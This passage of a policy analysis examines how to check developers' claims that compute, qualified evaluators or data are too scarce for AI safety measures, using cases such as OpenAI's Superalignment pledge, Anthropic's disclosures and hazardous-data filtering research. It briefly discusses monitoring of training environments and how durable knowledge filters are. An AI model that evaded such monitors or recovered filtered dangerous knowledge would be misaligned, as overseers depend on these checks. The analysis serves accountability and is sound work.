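OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team shows how hard it is to check a claim about how a laboratory divides its compute without records. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced the team, which would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

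"Secured to date" limits the promise to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which could include chips it had ordered or reserved but not yet received. Many readers missed this limit. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which could easily be read as a fifth of a much larger and growing amount.

OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, when it had about 25 members. Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Fortune, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the July 2023 amount. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute in between. Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely refused the team's flex requests.

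About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work gave Kahn this account anonymously because, they said, they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Five of them said the problems grew worse after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, while one said they had existed from the start. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, put part of the account on the record when he resigned, writing publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

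If the account is accurate, the team was short of compute because OpenAI allocated it elsewhere. An argument that 25 people had no use for a fifth of OpenAI's compute would not explain why the company refused requests that would have left the team with far less than that.

One source told Kahn that nobody had ever settled how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year. The first reading requires four times as much compute as the second. Under the third, OpenAI would have until July 2027 to deliver most of the compute, so low figures for 2023 and 2024 would not prove that it had broken its promise.

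OpenAI later gave the pledge a broader purpose. In 2024, US senators asked whether it would honour its commitment to give 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. They also left out "to date". OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety over several years, and that it had always meant this for safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team".

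OpenAI's 2023 announcement partly supports counting all safety work toward the compute it promised. OpenAI called the new team its main research bet on aligning superintelligence but expected many teams to contribute. However, the promised compute was for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI described the team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If all safety work counted, OpenAI could keep the promise by testing and monitoring its products, without using any of the compute to align superintelligence.

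### One allocation, several percentages

The totals in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) show how much a safety team's share of compute depends on the total it is measured against. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, the closest date to the pledge for which it has a figure. Twenty per cent of that is 20,600. The table shows what share of OpenAI's total those 20,600 would be if a safety team had kept exactly that many for two years.

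| Compared with | H100-equivalents | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| All OpenAI's compute, end of 2023 | 103,000 | 20% |
| All OpenAI's compute, end of 2024 | 386,000 | 5.3% |
| All OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1.2% |
| Research compute only, end of 2025 | about 870,000 | 2.4% |

The last row uses Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research (including training). A company could truthfully report any of these percentages. A critic who wanted a low number would choose 1.2%, and the company would choose 20%.

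The same effect can make an increase look like a cut. If the team's allocation had tripled to 61,800, its share would still have fallen from 20% to 3.5%. So an assessor should ask for the number of chip-hours as well as the percentage, and the date of each.

In April 2026, the New Yorker reported that the team received 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute. Growth in OpenAI's compute could explain such a low share only if it was calculated from a much later total. If OpenAI's compute grew at a steady rate during 2024, it had about 170,000 H100-equivalents when the team ended in May. The promised 20,600 would have been 12% of that, and a larger share earlier. So if the New Yorker's figure refers to the compute OpenAI had while the team existed, the team received far less than a constant 20,600 H100-equivalents. The figure would then be consistent with the pledge only if OpenAI had planned to deliver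 most of the compute later.

The broader reading in OpenAI's letter to the senators makes the promise much easier to keep. In the earlier illustration, monitoring a tenth of a laboratory's inference took 1% of its fleet. For a fleet of OpenAI's size at the end of 2025, that is about 17,400 H100-equivalents, which is most of the 20,600 even before any research is counted.

### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

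Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that laboratories publish how they allocate compute, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

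News outlets disagreed about what a second figure, 12%, measured. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* described it as the share of compute for AI-run research that went to safety. EconoTimes described it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research, which is not a measure of safety work. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* combined the two numbers and reported that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring". This changed the denominator from research compute to all compute, and the activity from safety work in general to monitoring.

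The accounts suggest that training, research and internal use took 66% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of the year. If research took the same share in July, then 6% of research compute was about 4% of the total. The total for safety could be higher, because the filters that protect Anthropic's products may not count as research.

The 6% may also be low because of how Anthropic classified the work. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. This cautious rule makes the company less likely to exaggerate its commitment to safety. But another laboratory could count the same mixed work as safety and report a much higher share, so percentages from different laboratories are comparable only if the laboratories use the same rule.

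One week is also a small sample. A large training run that started or finished that week could have changed the percentage without any change in the safety team's compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, where they would have access to internal data and track measurements like these. They could check whether that week was typical.

### Measure 8.2 of the EU code

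Measure 8.2 of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, requires a developer's management bodies, such as its board, to oversee whether the people responsible for managing serious risks from its models have appropriate resources, including staff and compute. The measure sets no percentage, and what is appropriate depends on the risks, so a laboratory can't show compliance just by reporting that safety received 6% or 20% of resources.

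A regular report to the board would be better evidence if it listed how much compute each risk team requested and received, who refused the rest and why, and which tests the team then dropped or postponed. A regulator could check a few entries against the scheduler logs. Minutes that record only that directors "discussed resources" would be weak evidence, because a board could produce them without having seen any figures.

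The paper should also explain how each refusal affects the risk. In the hypothetical test described earlier, a model attempted each of 500 tasks 20 times, which took 80,000 chip-hours. Suppose managers approve only 40,000, so the testers cut the attempts to ten per task. If the model can complete a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, the chance that the testers see it succeed at least once falls from 64% to 40%. Directors who know this can decide whether the other 40,000 chip-hours, worth $120,000 at $3 each, are better used elsewhere. If managers refuse such requests and the board never hears about them, the laboratory will find it hard to argue that its board provides oversight.

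## Whether there are enough qualified people

A laboratory that frees 80,000 chip-hours for a test still needs people to design the test and interpret the results. The dispute in Illinois showed that these people are harder to count than chips. Labour economists have developed ways to test similar claims from employers who say they cannot find welders or technicians.

### How economists test a labour shortage

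The UK's Migration Advisory Committee advises the government on which occupations are so short of workers that employers should be able to recruit abroad more easily. Employers who claim a shortage benefit if the committee believes them, much as an AI developer benefits if a regulator believes that no evaluators are available. Most of the questions in the committee's method also apply to claimed shortages of AI safety staff.

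The Migration Advisory Committee first looks for signs that employers are struggling to hire, according to its *Shortage Methodology review* (2023). It then considers whether recruiting abroad is a sensible response, because employers might instead fill the posts by raising pay, improving conditions, training people or automating some of the work. If better pay would end a shortage, the shortage is a high price in the sense used earlier.

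The Migration Advisory Committee's *Temporary Shortage List* (2026) uses four statistical indicators of shortage and compares most occupations' trends since 2019 with the UK average. The table adds other possible explanations for each indicator, and how well it would measure a shortage of AI evaluators.

| Sign of shortage | Why it might appear | Another explanation | Use in a field of a few thousand people |
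|---|---|---|---|
| Pay rises faster than average | Employers compete for scarce workers | Pay is catching up from a low level | Poor as a survey average, but individual offers are informative |
| Hours rise | Employers give existing staff overtime | Staff want more hours | Poor in surveys, but an evaluator's own timesheets can help |
| More job adverts per 100 employees | Employers recruit harder | The field is growing and filling its posts | Poor, because one new team can double the figure |
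| Adverts stay open longer | Few suitable people apply | The pay is too low or the criteria too strict | Good, if the assessor can see the pay and the criteria |

None of these signs is decisive alone. In 2017 Alan Manning, then chairman of the Migration Advisory Committee, wrote that the committee had never used its indicators "in a mechanical way". In 2026 the data rarely pointed clearly to a shortage, so the committee relied mostly on written evidence from government departments and employers, and it called that evidence "generally weak".

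The committee considered 82 occupations, and departments submitted plans for 46 of them. It rejected seven of the 46 because it found no shortage, and another seven because the plans for using British workers were not credible. It recommended 28 for the list, all for 18 months instead of the usual three years. It gave borderline cases the benefit of the doubt, so its recommendations do not show that all 28 claims were true. Some of the failed claims were weakened by their own evidence, such as forecasts in which demand for workers grew while supply stayed perfectly flat. A forecast that uses the number of AI auditors in 2026 as the supply for 2028 makes the same mistake.

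National statistics are nearly useless for a field as small as AI evaluation. The committee excluded pay figures based on fewer than 30 people. A survey that samples one worker in 100 would include about 30 people from an occupation of 3,000. The statistics would also group evaluators with other software and research staff, whose average pay is a poor guide to what evaluators earn. In its 2023 review, the committee considered estimating the missing data for small occupations but decided that this could mislead, so it sought evidence from employers and other interested parties.

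An assessor judging whether AI evaluators are scarce can do better because the field is small enough to survey in full. The assessor could ask every evaluation organisation how many posts it advertised in the past year, what it offered to pay, how many applicants passed its tests, how many declined an offer and why, and how much work it turned away. Refusals over pay suggest that qualified people are available at a higher price. If almost nobody passes the tests even at high pay, the shortage is more likely to be real. The assessor could also ask about former evaluators who now do other work, since the committee's 2023 method counted former workers who might return.

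In its *June 2026 progress report*, METR credits "strong interest from candidates" and generous donors for its success in hiring researchers, operations staff and policy staff. METR is one of the best-known evaluators and was describing its own achievements, so other organisations may find hiring harder. But its account is hard to reconcile with a claim that nobody suitable is available at any salary.

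### Counting the specialists

The most detailed count of safety researchers is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an online post that estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy. (Two people working half-time make one full-time equivalent.) The post describes its method as an intuitive guess, made after checking each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

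The list includes three organizations as evaluation specialists: METR with 31 people, Apollo Research with 19, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, with 50 technical staff. That makes 100 people, half of them in the private sector.

These figures are probably too low. One reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the list had 30. Another pointed out that each new edition had raised the estimates for earlier years, and suggested that the current estimate might be 50% to 100% too low. The author replied that a change of method explained part of the increase. The list also leaves out accounting firms and people who work on safety only some of the time. But it includes people who study theory or run training programmes and may never have tested a model.

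The post estimates that the number of technical staff grows by 21% a year, which would take it from 604 in 2025 to about 1,070 in 2028. But the author assumed that each organisation had always been its current size, so the 21% includes growth from new organisations and leaves out hiring by existing ones.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested a much smaller number, writing in March that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Her estimate was rough and concerned staffing at AI companies, so it does not count the people a company could hire from outside.

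Another approach is to count the evaluations that outsiders already do. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Developers did 68% of these evaluations internally, which leaves about 166. The same few outside organisations appear repeatedly. This could mean that few others are capable, or that developers seldom ask anyone else. The count cannot show which, because system cards do not include evaluators that nobody hired.

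The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, wrote that outside assessors can extend a developer's own capabilities and capacity. This suggests that some such assessors exist, although the developers may have had narrow technical tests in mind rather than a full audit.

The wider assurance workforce of accountants, security testers and certification staff is much larger than this group of specialists. Whether these workers add to the supply of qualified evaluators depends on what the law requires evaluators to do.

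### How the definition changes the count

The 2025 list can be used to support almost any answer about whether there are enough qualified people. The first four rows of the table below come from the list's estimates, but the percentages in the last three rows are invented.

| Requirement added at each step | People left |
|---|---|
| Works on technical AI safety | 604 |
| Does not work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta | 514 |
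| Works for a specialist in evaluation | 100 |
| Works in the private sector | 50 |
| Is an expert in one kind of danger, such as biological weapons (20%) | 10 |
| Holds a security clearance (50%) | 5 |
| Has received no money from the developer for two years (60%) | 3 |

Using the same list, a trade association could say that three people are qualified and a campaigner could say 604. An assessor should ask, for each requirement, what would go wrong without it.

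Security clearance, for instance, matters only if the test involves classified information. Even then, the rule might require people to hold a clearance already or only to obtain one before the test starts. If clearance takes six months and the deadline is 18 months away, the second requirement excludes only people the government would refuse to clear.

Applying the requirements to a team instead of to each member makes the biggest difference. A biologist who has never tested an AI model could then work with an evaluator who knows little biology. The 20% in the table would no longer limit the supply, because the biologist could come from outside the list. Each member would still need to be independent, because one with a stake in the result might influence the whole team.

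Multiplying percentages can also mislead when the requirements are related. Of the ten experts in the table, five hold a clearance and six are independent, and the table treats these traits as unrelated. But people with clearances may be more likely to have worked for governments and less likely to have taken a developer's money. Anywhere from one to five of the experts could meet both requirements. The claimant should therefore count the people who meet every requirement.

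Requiring independence from developers could exclude many of the most experienced evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers fund some of the organisations that help evaluate their models. Banning all such funding would protect against bias, but also exclude evaluators who may have no other way to pay their staff. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund. If the fund chose the evaluators, they could accept industry money without depending on the company they were testing.

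The number of people needed also depends on how long they have. If a test takes 100 person-days of work, an evaluator needs five people to finish it in 20 working days and 20 people to finish it in five, assuming the work can be divided. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer that allows so little time increases the number of evaluators needed, and so contributes to a shortage it may later cite.

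Developers also have limited staff to support outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that giving evaluators longer and deeper access takes up the time of employees who supervise them and protect company secrets, and that a company may have few people experienced in this work. They suggest using standard terms to shorten negotiations and appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. If a developer has tried neither, its claim that its staff cannot handle the work is weak.

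### What redeployment can test

A claimant's past decisions are good evidence of which staff it can move. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a push that the company's security team began in early April. Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

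Anthropic could do this, so it did not have an absolute shortage of general engineers. Its shortage before April came from how it allocated them, and it ended that shortage within months by delaying products. Anthropic did not say how long the 150 engineers stayed on average, but if it was three months, they supplied about 38 person-years of work. When another large developer says it has no engineers for a safety measure, the assessor can ask why it could not do something similar. A small developer may have a better answer, because it may have fewer than 150 engineers in total.

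The kind of work matters as much as the number of people. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems, blocked outgoing network traffic by default and retired old infrastructure. An experienced software engineer can probably learn much of this work quickly with guidance from security staff. There is no evidence in Anthropic's account that the same engineer could judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a nuclear weapon.

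Anthropic appears to have looked outside the company for that kind of knowledge. OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, reported in July that the company was hiring 32 specialists to prevent misuse in areas including nuclear weapons, explosives and financial fraud. The adverts show that Anthropic wanted these people, but not that it had trouble finding them. Dividing 32 by the 40 technical safety staff that the 2025 list gives for Anthropic yields 80 adverts per 100 employees, but this ratio is no better as evidence of a shortage because it compares different jobs in different years.

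Anthropic also ran short of people to review its training environments, the tasks on which a model practises. By spring it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a human had to decide what to do with each. Anthropic froze changes to the environments for about a month and asked the people who had built them to test and fix them. The freeze reduced the need for reviewers, and the builders added to the number available. At the end of August some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review.

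An assessor can check a claim that qualified staff are too scarce by dividing the required work into tasks. Suppose a measure needs 30 general engineers and ten specialists, and a laboratory employs 1,000 engineers. The laboratory could probably reassign 30 of its own engineers. If it cannot find the ten specialists, it has a case for relief only from the tasks that need them. Reassigning staff cannot supply independent evaluators, because those people would still work for the laboratory.

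### Public bodies that lack staff

Governments make the same claim about their own regulators. The 2025 list counts 75 people at AISI (50 technical and 25 in governance), 50 at the EU AI Office and ten at CAISI in the United States. These are guesses at how many people work on AI safety, so each body's total staff may be much larger. The list classes all ten people at CAISI as non-technical, which is a reason to doubt that figure in particular.

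If the figures for AISI and CAISI are even roughly right, a general lack of experts is unlikely to explain the gap between them, because the United States has far more AI specialists than the United Kingdom. Budgets, pay and political priorities are more plausible explanations, and a government can change all of them.

Low pay can make a post look impossible to fill. If the top of a public pay scale is well below what laboratories offer, a vacancy may stay open for a year because qualified people do not apply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who helped draft the AI Act, said in 2025 that most member states were "almost broke" and were losing technical experts to technology companies that paid more.

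Higher pay could solve one national authority's shortage of specialists without solving Europe's, at least until more people are trained. If an authority needed ten specialists and had to offer each €100,000 a year above its normal scale, it would spend an extra €1 million a year, which need not be a large sum for one country. But if all 27 member states did this, they would need 270 people, equal to 45% of the technical safety researchers on the 2025 list, and would be bidding against each other as well as the laboratories.

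Sharing staff would reduce the number of qualified people needed. EU countries have divided some AI Act duties among many bodies. According to the newsletter, Portugal named 14 authorities to protect fundamental rights, Bulgaria nine and Slovakia two. These authorities do not each need their own model testers, because one European team could do the technical work and share its results with them.

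In 2025 the AI Office also prepared a €9.08 million tender for outside help with assessing general-purpose models. Five of the six lots covered particular risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and the sixth covered testing software. If a specialist cost €200,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the whole sum would pay for about 45 years of one specialist's work. An assessor who counted only the office's employees would miss this capacity. However, the contractors may belong to the same small pool of experts that developers hire from, and the office needs enough experts of its own to notice when a contractor's work is poor.

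*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends using private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly so that the public need not rely entirely on governments for technical skill and capacity. This would move much of the testing out of government, but the auditors might employ the same people who would otherwise work for regulators.

A government can have its own reasons to overstate a shortage. An agency that says it lacks staff may get a larger budget, and a government that does not want to enforce a rule can use the shortage as an excuse. Zenner suggested that even countries with healthy finances might hesitate to act against AI companies in which they were investing. So a parliament should ask an agency the same questions a developer would have to answer: how many posts it advertised, at what pay, who declined them, and whether it spent its budget for contractors.

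The workload needs checking too, because an agency with enough staff for the year can still have too few in a busy month. Suppose CAISI had ten testers who worked 48 weeks a year, and each evaluation took five of them four weeks. They could complete 24 evaluations a year, which might be plenty. But if three developers submitted models in the same week, the third would have to wait four weeks for its evaluation to start. Under the proposed US framework described earlier, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. A rule that spaced out submissions might help more than a few extra hires.

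### Whether a requirement creates its own supply

Supporters of compulsory evaluation argue that evaluators are few because nobody has to hire them. A legal requirement, they say, would give evaluation firms steady customers, and the firms would then recruit and train more evaluators. METR's experience fits this argument, since it hired successfully once it had both money and applicants.

How many more qualified people a rule requires depends on the work it demands. Suppose ten developers each need a yearly audit that takes six people three months. Together, the audits would need the equivalent of 15 full-time people, which is modest compared with the 50 people the 2025 list gives for METR and Apollo Research. Accounting and security firms could supply some of the staff. But if all ten audits fell in the same three months, they would need 60 people at once. The regulator could avoid this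 peak by staggering the due dates.

The supply of qualified people will grow faster for some skills than for others. A security firm can hire more testers within months if it has contracts to fund them. Leading an evaluation of biological risks may require years of experience, and the few people who have it must supervise newcomers as well as do their own work. For skills like these, a mandate with a short deadline would mainly raise the pay of existing experts.

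The number of evaluators may also grow faster than their skill. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* reports that evaluators often have to invent the test they administer. For example, a car industry client worried that an AI system would distract drivers, a risk that no existing test covered. AI agents, which carry out long series of actions, are even harder to test, and the founder of one assurance firm said there was no settled way to do it. Without an agreed test, a regulator will struggle to tell a careful new firm from a careless one, and a developer may prefer the one that finds fewer problems.

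Anthropic has strong technical staff, but the people reviewing its training environments sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say whether these reviewers were overworked or lacked expertise, but adding more reviewers would not have helped much if they made the same mistakes.

Poor evaluations can still be better than none. Suppose ten models each have a dangerous ability. Experienced teams detect it 80% of the time but can test only five models, so they find four on average. New teams detect it 40% of the time. If the regulator has them test the other five models rather than exempting those models, they find two more on average but give clean reports to the other three. The extra testing helps if developers keep their other precautions after a clean report, but it may do harm if they treat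 the report as permission to drop them.

A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring the simpler checks first. Checking whether a company followed its own written procedures takes fewer rare skills than deciding whether a model could help make a weapon. Experienced evaluators could also retest a random sample of the models that new firms had passed, and the regulator could stop accepting reports from firms that missed too much. The retests would take up some of these evaluators' time, though, and they are among the scarcest staff.

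Testing earlier might also help. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Axios that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm, and some evaluators want to test models during training. This would spread the work over a longer period instead of one rushed week before release, so fewer people would be needed at once. However, it would probably increase the total work, and developers would have to give outsiders access to unfinished models.

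If a regulator grants relief, it could copy the condition that the Migration Advisory Committee attached to its 18-month recommendations. The committee wanted better plans for ending each shortage before any extension. It complained that departments had cited more than £800 million of spending on skills with little detail on how many people the money would train. A developer or trade association that asks for more time should say how many evaluators it will help to train, in which skills and by what date, and the regulator should check those numbers before it grants a second extension.

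## Whether there is enough data

A developer may say that a rule would leave it too little data to train a useful model, or that the data needed for a safety measure do not exist. The best-documented test of a claim about training data comes from a copyright dispute, so it applies to safety rules only by analogy.

### Training without unlicensed text

In 2023 a UK House of Lords committee asked what options developers had for building models without copyrighted data. OpenAI answered in its *Written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024) that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It said copyright covers almost every kind of human expression, including blog posts and software code. The only alternative it mentioned was public-domain books and drawings more than a century old. It did not discuss modern text whose owners let anyone use it, which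 is like leaving part of the market out of S, the obtainable supply.

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 7.6 terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text from 30 sources. They counted text as "openly licensed" only if its owner allowed anyone to use, change and share it for any purpose. Removing duplicates and poor-quality text left 1.8 terabytes. They trained two models called Comma, each with seven billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and compared them with models of the same size trained on as much unlicensed text.

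The table gives average scores on 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, then on the nine without coding. It leaves out four models that did worse on the 11 tests than the Comma model trained on the same amount of text.

| Model | Training tokens | All 11 tests | Nine tests without coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma (1T) | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 59.8 |
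| Comma (2T) | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 |

The Comma models kept up with their rivals overall, but only because they were good at coding. They did worst on tests of everyday common sense. On HellaSwag, one of these tests, the smaller run scored 62.6 against Llama's 76.2, perhaps because the collection contains little from personal blogs or about hobbies and sports. A rule can therefore leave a developer with enough text in total but too little of a particular kind.

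These results undermine the impression that a developer without unlicensed text would have only century-old books to work with. They are still consistent with what OpenAI literally wrote. Much openly licensed text is under copyright, so Comma was trained on copyrighted materials, with their owners' permission.

OpenAI was also writing about leading models, and small models released in 2023 and 2024 are much easier to match. Qwen3, which Kandpal and colleagues included to show the effect of a far larger training budget, did much better than any of the others. At roughly four bytes per token, the 1.8 terabytes come to about 460 billion tokens. Even the shorter Comma run used many sources six times, and the longer one used some of them 16 times. A developer that wanted 36 trillion tokens would have to go through the whole collection about 78 times, and Kandpal and colleagues warn that heavy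 repetition may bring diminishing returns. So a claim that openly licensed English text is too scarce for a model like Qwen3 could well be right, at least for now. The supply is growing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

The shortage also depends on how a rule defines permitted data. *Apertus* (2025) describes models of up to 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Their developers excluded websites that had opted out of automated collection, even those that opted out after their text was gathered, but did not require the remaining text to have an open licence. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) found that respecting opt-outs reduced performance only slightly. However, it tested only models that a university could afford to train, and it warned that the gap might widen as more websites opt out.

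Whether there is enough data also depends on the language. *The German Commons* (2025) gathered 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, so a training run of one trillion tokens on this text alone would have to use it about six and a half times.

The copyright dispute continued, and in 2026 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published another report on it, *AI, copyright and the creative industries*.

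### What a success or a failure proves

Building something that a claimant called impossible refutes the claim, at least at that scale and under that rule. A failed attempt is weaker evidence because the team may have lacked money, skill or a good method.

Before the Common Pile, other teams released openly licensed datasets that produced weaker models. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on three of them and got average scores of 36.2 to 37.6. The same model scored 40.8 when trained on their own Comma dataset and 43.7 on FineWeb, a well-filtered collection of unlicensed web text. Better collection and selection closed about half of the gap to FineWeb, which an assessor who had looked only at the earlier datasets might have blamed entirely on the licence rule. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), an independent comparison, also found that the Comma dataset beat one of the earlier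 ones and trailed the best curated datasets. It concluded that licensing status alone does not predict performance.

Suppose an assessor thinks a claim of impossibility is as likely to be true as false. If a capable team would succeed half the time when success is possible, its failure raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 67%. If a poorly funded team would succeed only 10% of the time, its failure raises the probability to 53%. A claimant that cites its own failed attempt should therefore show what it spent and which methods it tried.

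Demonstrations are hardest to arrange for the largest models, because few organisations other than the claimants can afford to train one. An assessor could instead ask a laboratory to train smaller models of several sizes, with and without the restricted data, and check whether the performance gap grows with size.

Such trends can mislead. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied filtering text for quality rather than safety. It found that filtering helps when compute is limited, but projected that raw web text would eventually do better, in some cases only at about 10^30 operations. That is 10,000 times the threshold in the Illinois act. A rule that appears not to hurt a model's performance in small experiments might still hurt it at a much larger scale.

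### Removing hazardous material

A safety rule might require developers to remove text that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A developer could object that this filtering would use too much compute or discard too much useful text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested both objections on models with 6.9 billion parameters, using fairly harmless biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their filter passes any document containing at least two listed terms to a small classifier. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, reports in a summary also titled *Deep Ignorance* that the filter screened more than 400 million documents.

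The classifier used about 0.83% as much compute as training the model. The filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost about $8,600 at the earlier rate of $3 per chip-hour. The share should be smaller for larger models, because training compute grows with both the amount of text and the size of the model, whereas filtering compute grows only with the amount of text. If a model ten times as large were trained on the same text with the same filter, the share would be about 0.08%.

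A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the term list caught. It discarded 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability on tests unrelated to biology, but cautioned that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests miss.

The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one because some of the remaining text was reused. If the discarded documents were of average length, a developer that removed 8.42% of its documents would have to repeat about 9% of the remaining text. That is far less repetition than the six to 16 passes in the Comma runs, so a claim that this kind of filter leaves too little text would need unusually strong evidence.

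Anthropic ran a similar experiment on its own models. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers found no significant loss on tests of other abilities. However, they replaced the discarded documents with others from a larger pool, so the experiment does not show what would happen to a laboratory with no spare text.

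Filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents can save useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest model trained on token-filtered data predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent was about a 30th of the compute. The token filter slightly reduced knowledge of biology, the nearest subject, but did not affect test results in more distant subjects.

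The loss can be larger for specialised scientific models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes earlier results for ESM3-open, a protein model whose developers removed many viral proteins from its training data. Its predictions for viral proteins became much worse, while those for other proteins hardly changed. The loss would mostly affect virologists with legitimate uses for such a model. A developer could truthfully say that the rule makes its model less useful to them, but this is an objection to the rule's aim and does not show that the remaining data are too scarce.

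A data filter is only worth requiring if it works, and the evidence on how long the protection lasts is mixed. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, but they could still use such information if someone put it in the prompt. *DETER* (2026), which used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, found that training on 100,000 tokens of medical text brought its largest filtered model back to the unfiltered model's level. Also suppressing the knowledge during training raised this to about two million. The results are hard to compare because O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions, while *DETER* measured how well a model predicted text.

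The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities but lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to the dataset's quality as obstacles. Developers could help show how serious these obstacles are. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, said that the large companies have the resources to filter but keep their training methods secret. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers' published descriptions of their models often omit how much data they filtered and how much compute this took. A developer that claims scarcity should supply both figures, along with test scores for two models, one trained with the filter and one without.

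### Missing test data

A developer might also say that it cannot test for a danger because no suitable test data exist. The assessor should find out whether anyone has made such data, how much they would cost to make, and whether somebody has them but will not share them.

Chen and colleagues needed documents labelled harmful or harmless to check their classifiers. None were available, so they had language models write some. The classifier that did best on these artificial documents took too much compute to run on the whole training set, so they tried it as a second check after a classifier that needed less. The combined filter slightly increased hazardous knowledge instead of reducing it. They suspected the reason was that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

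Anthropic had a similar problem with a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, because real conversations often fell into grey areas that artificial examples captured poorly. A laboratory that can generate test data can't claim to have none, but it may be right that the data are not good enough. It should then have to show how results on the artificial data differ from results on a small sample of real material.

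Expert-written data are often expensive but still obtainable. O'Brien and colleagues report that WMDP, a public set of questions and documents that uses fairly harmless material as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to make. A large developer could easily afford that, though a university team might not. Paying experts also does not guarantee a good test. On the biology questions, always choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. To address this, O'Brien and colleagues discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. An assessor should count only the usable questions and ask whether the claimant has tried to repair the rest.

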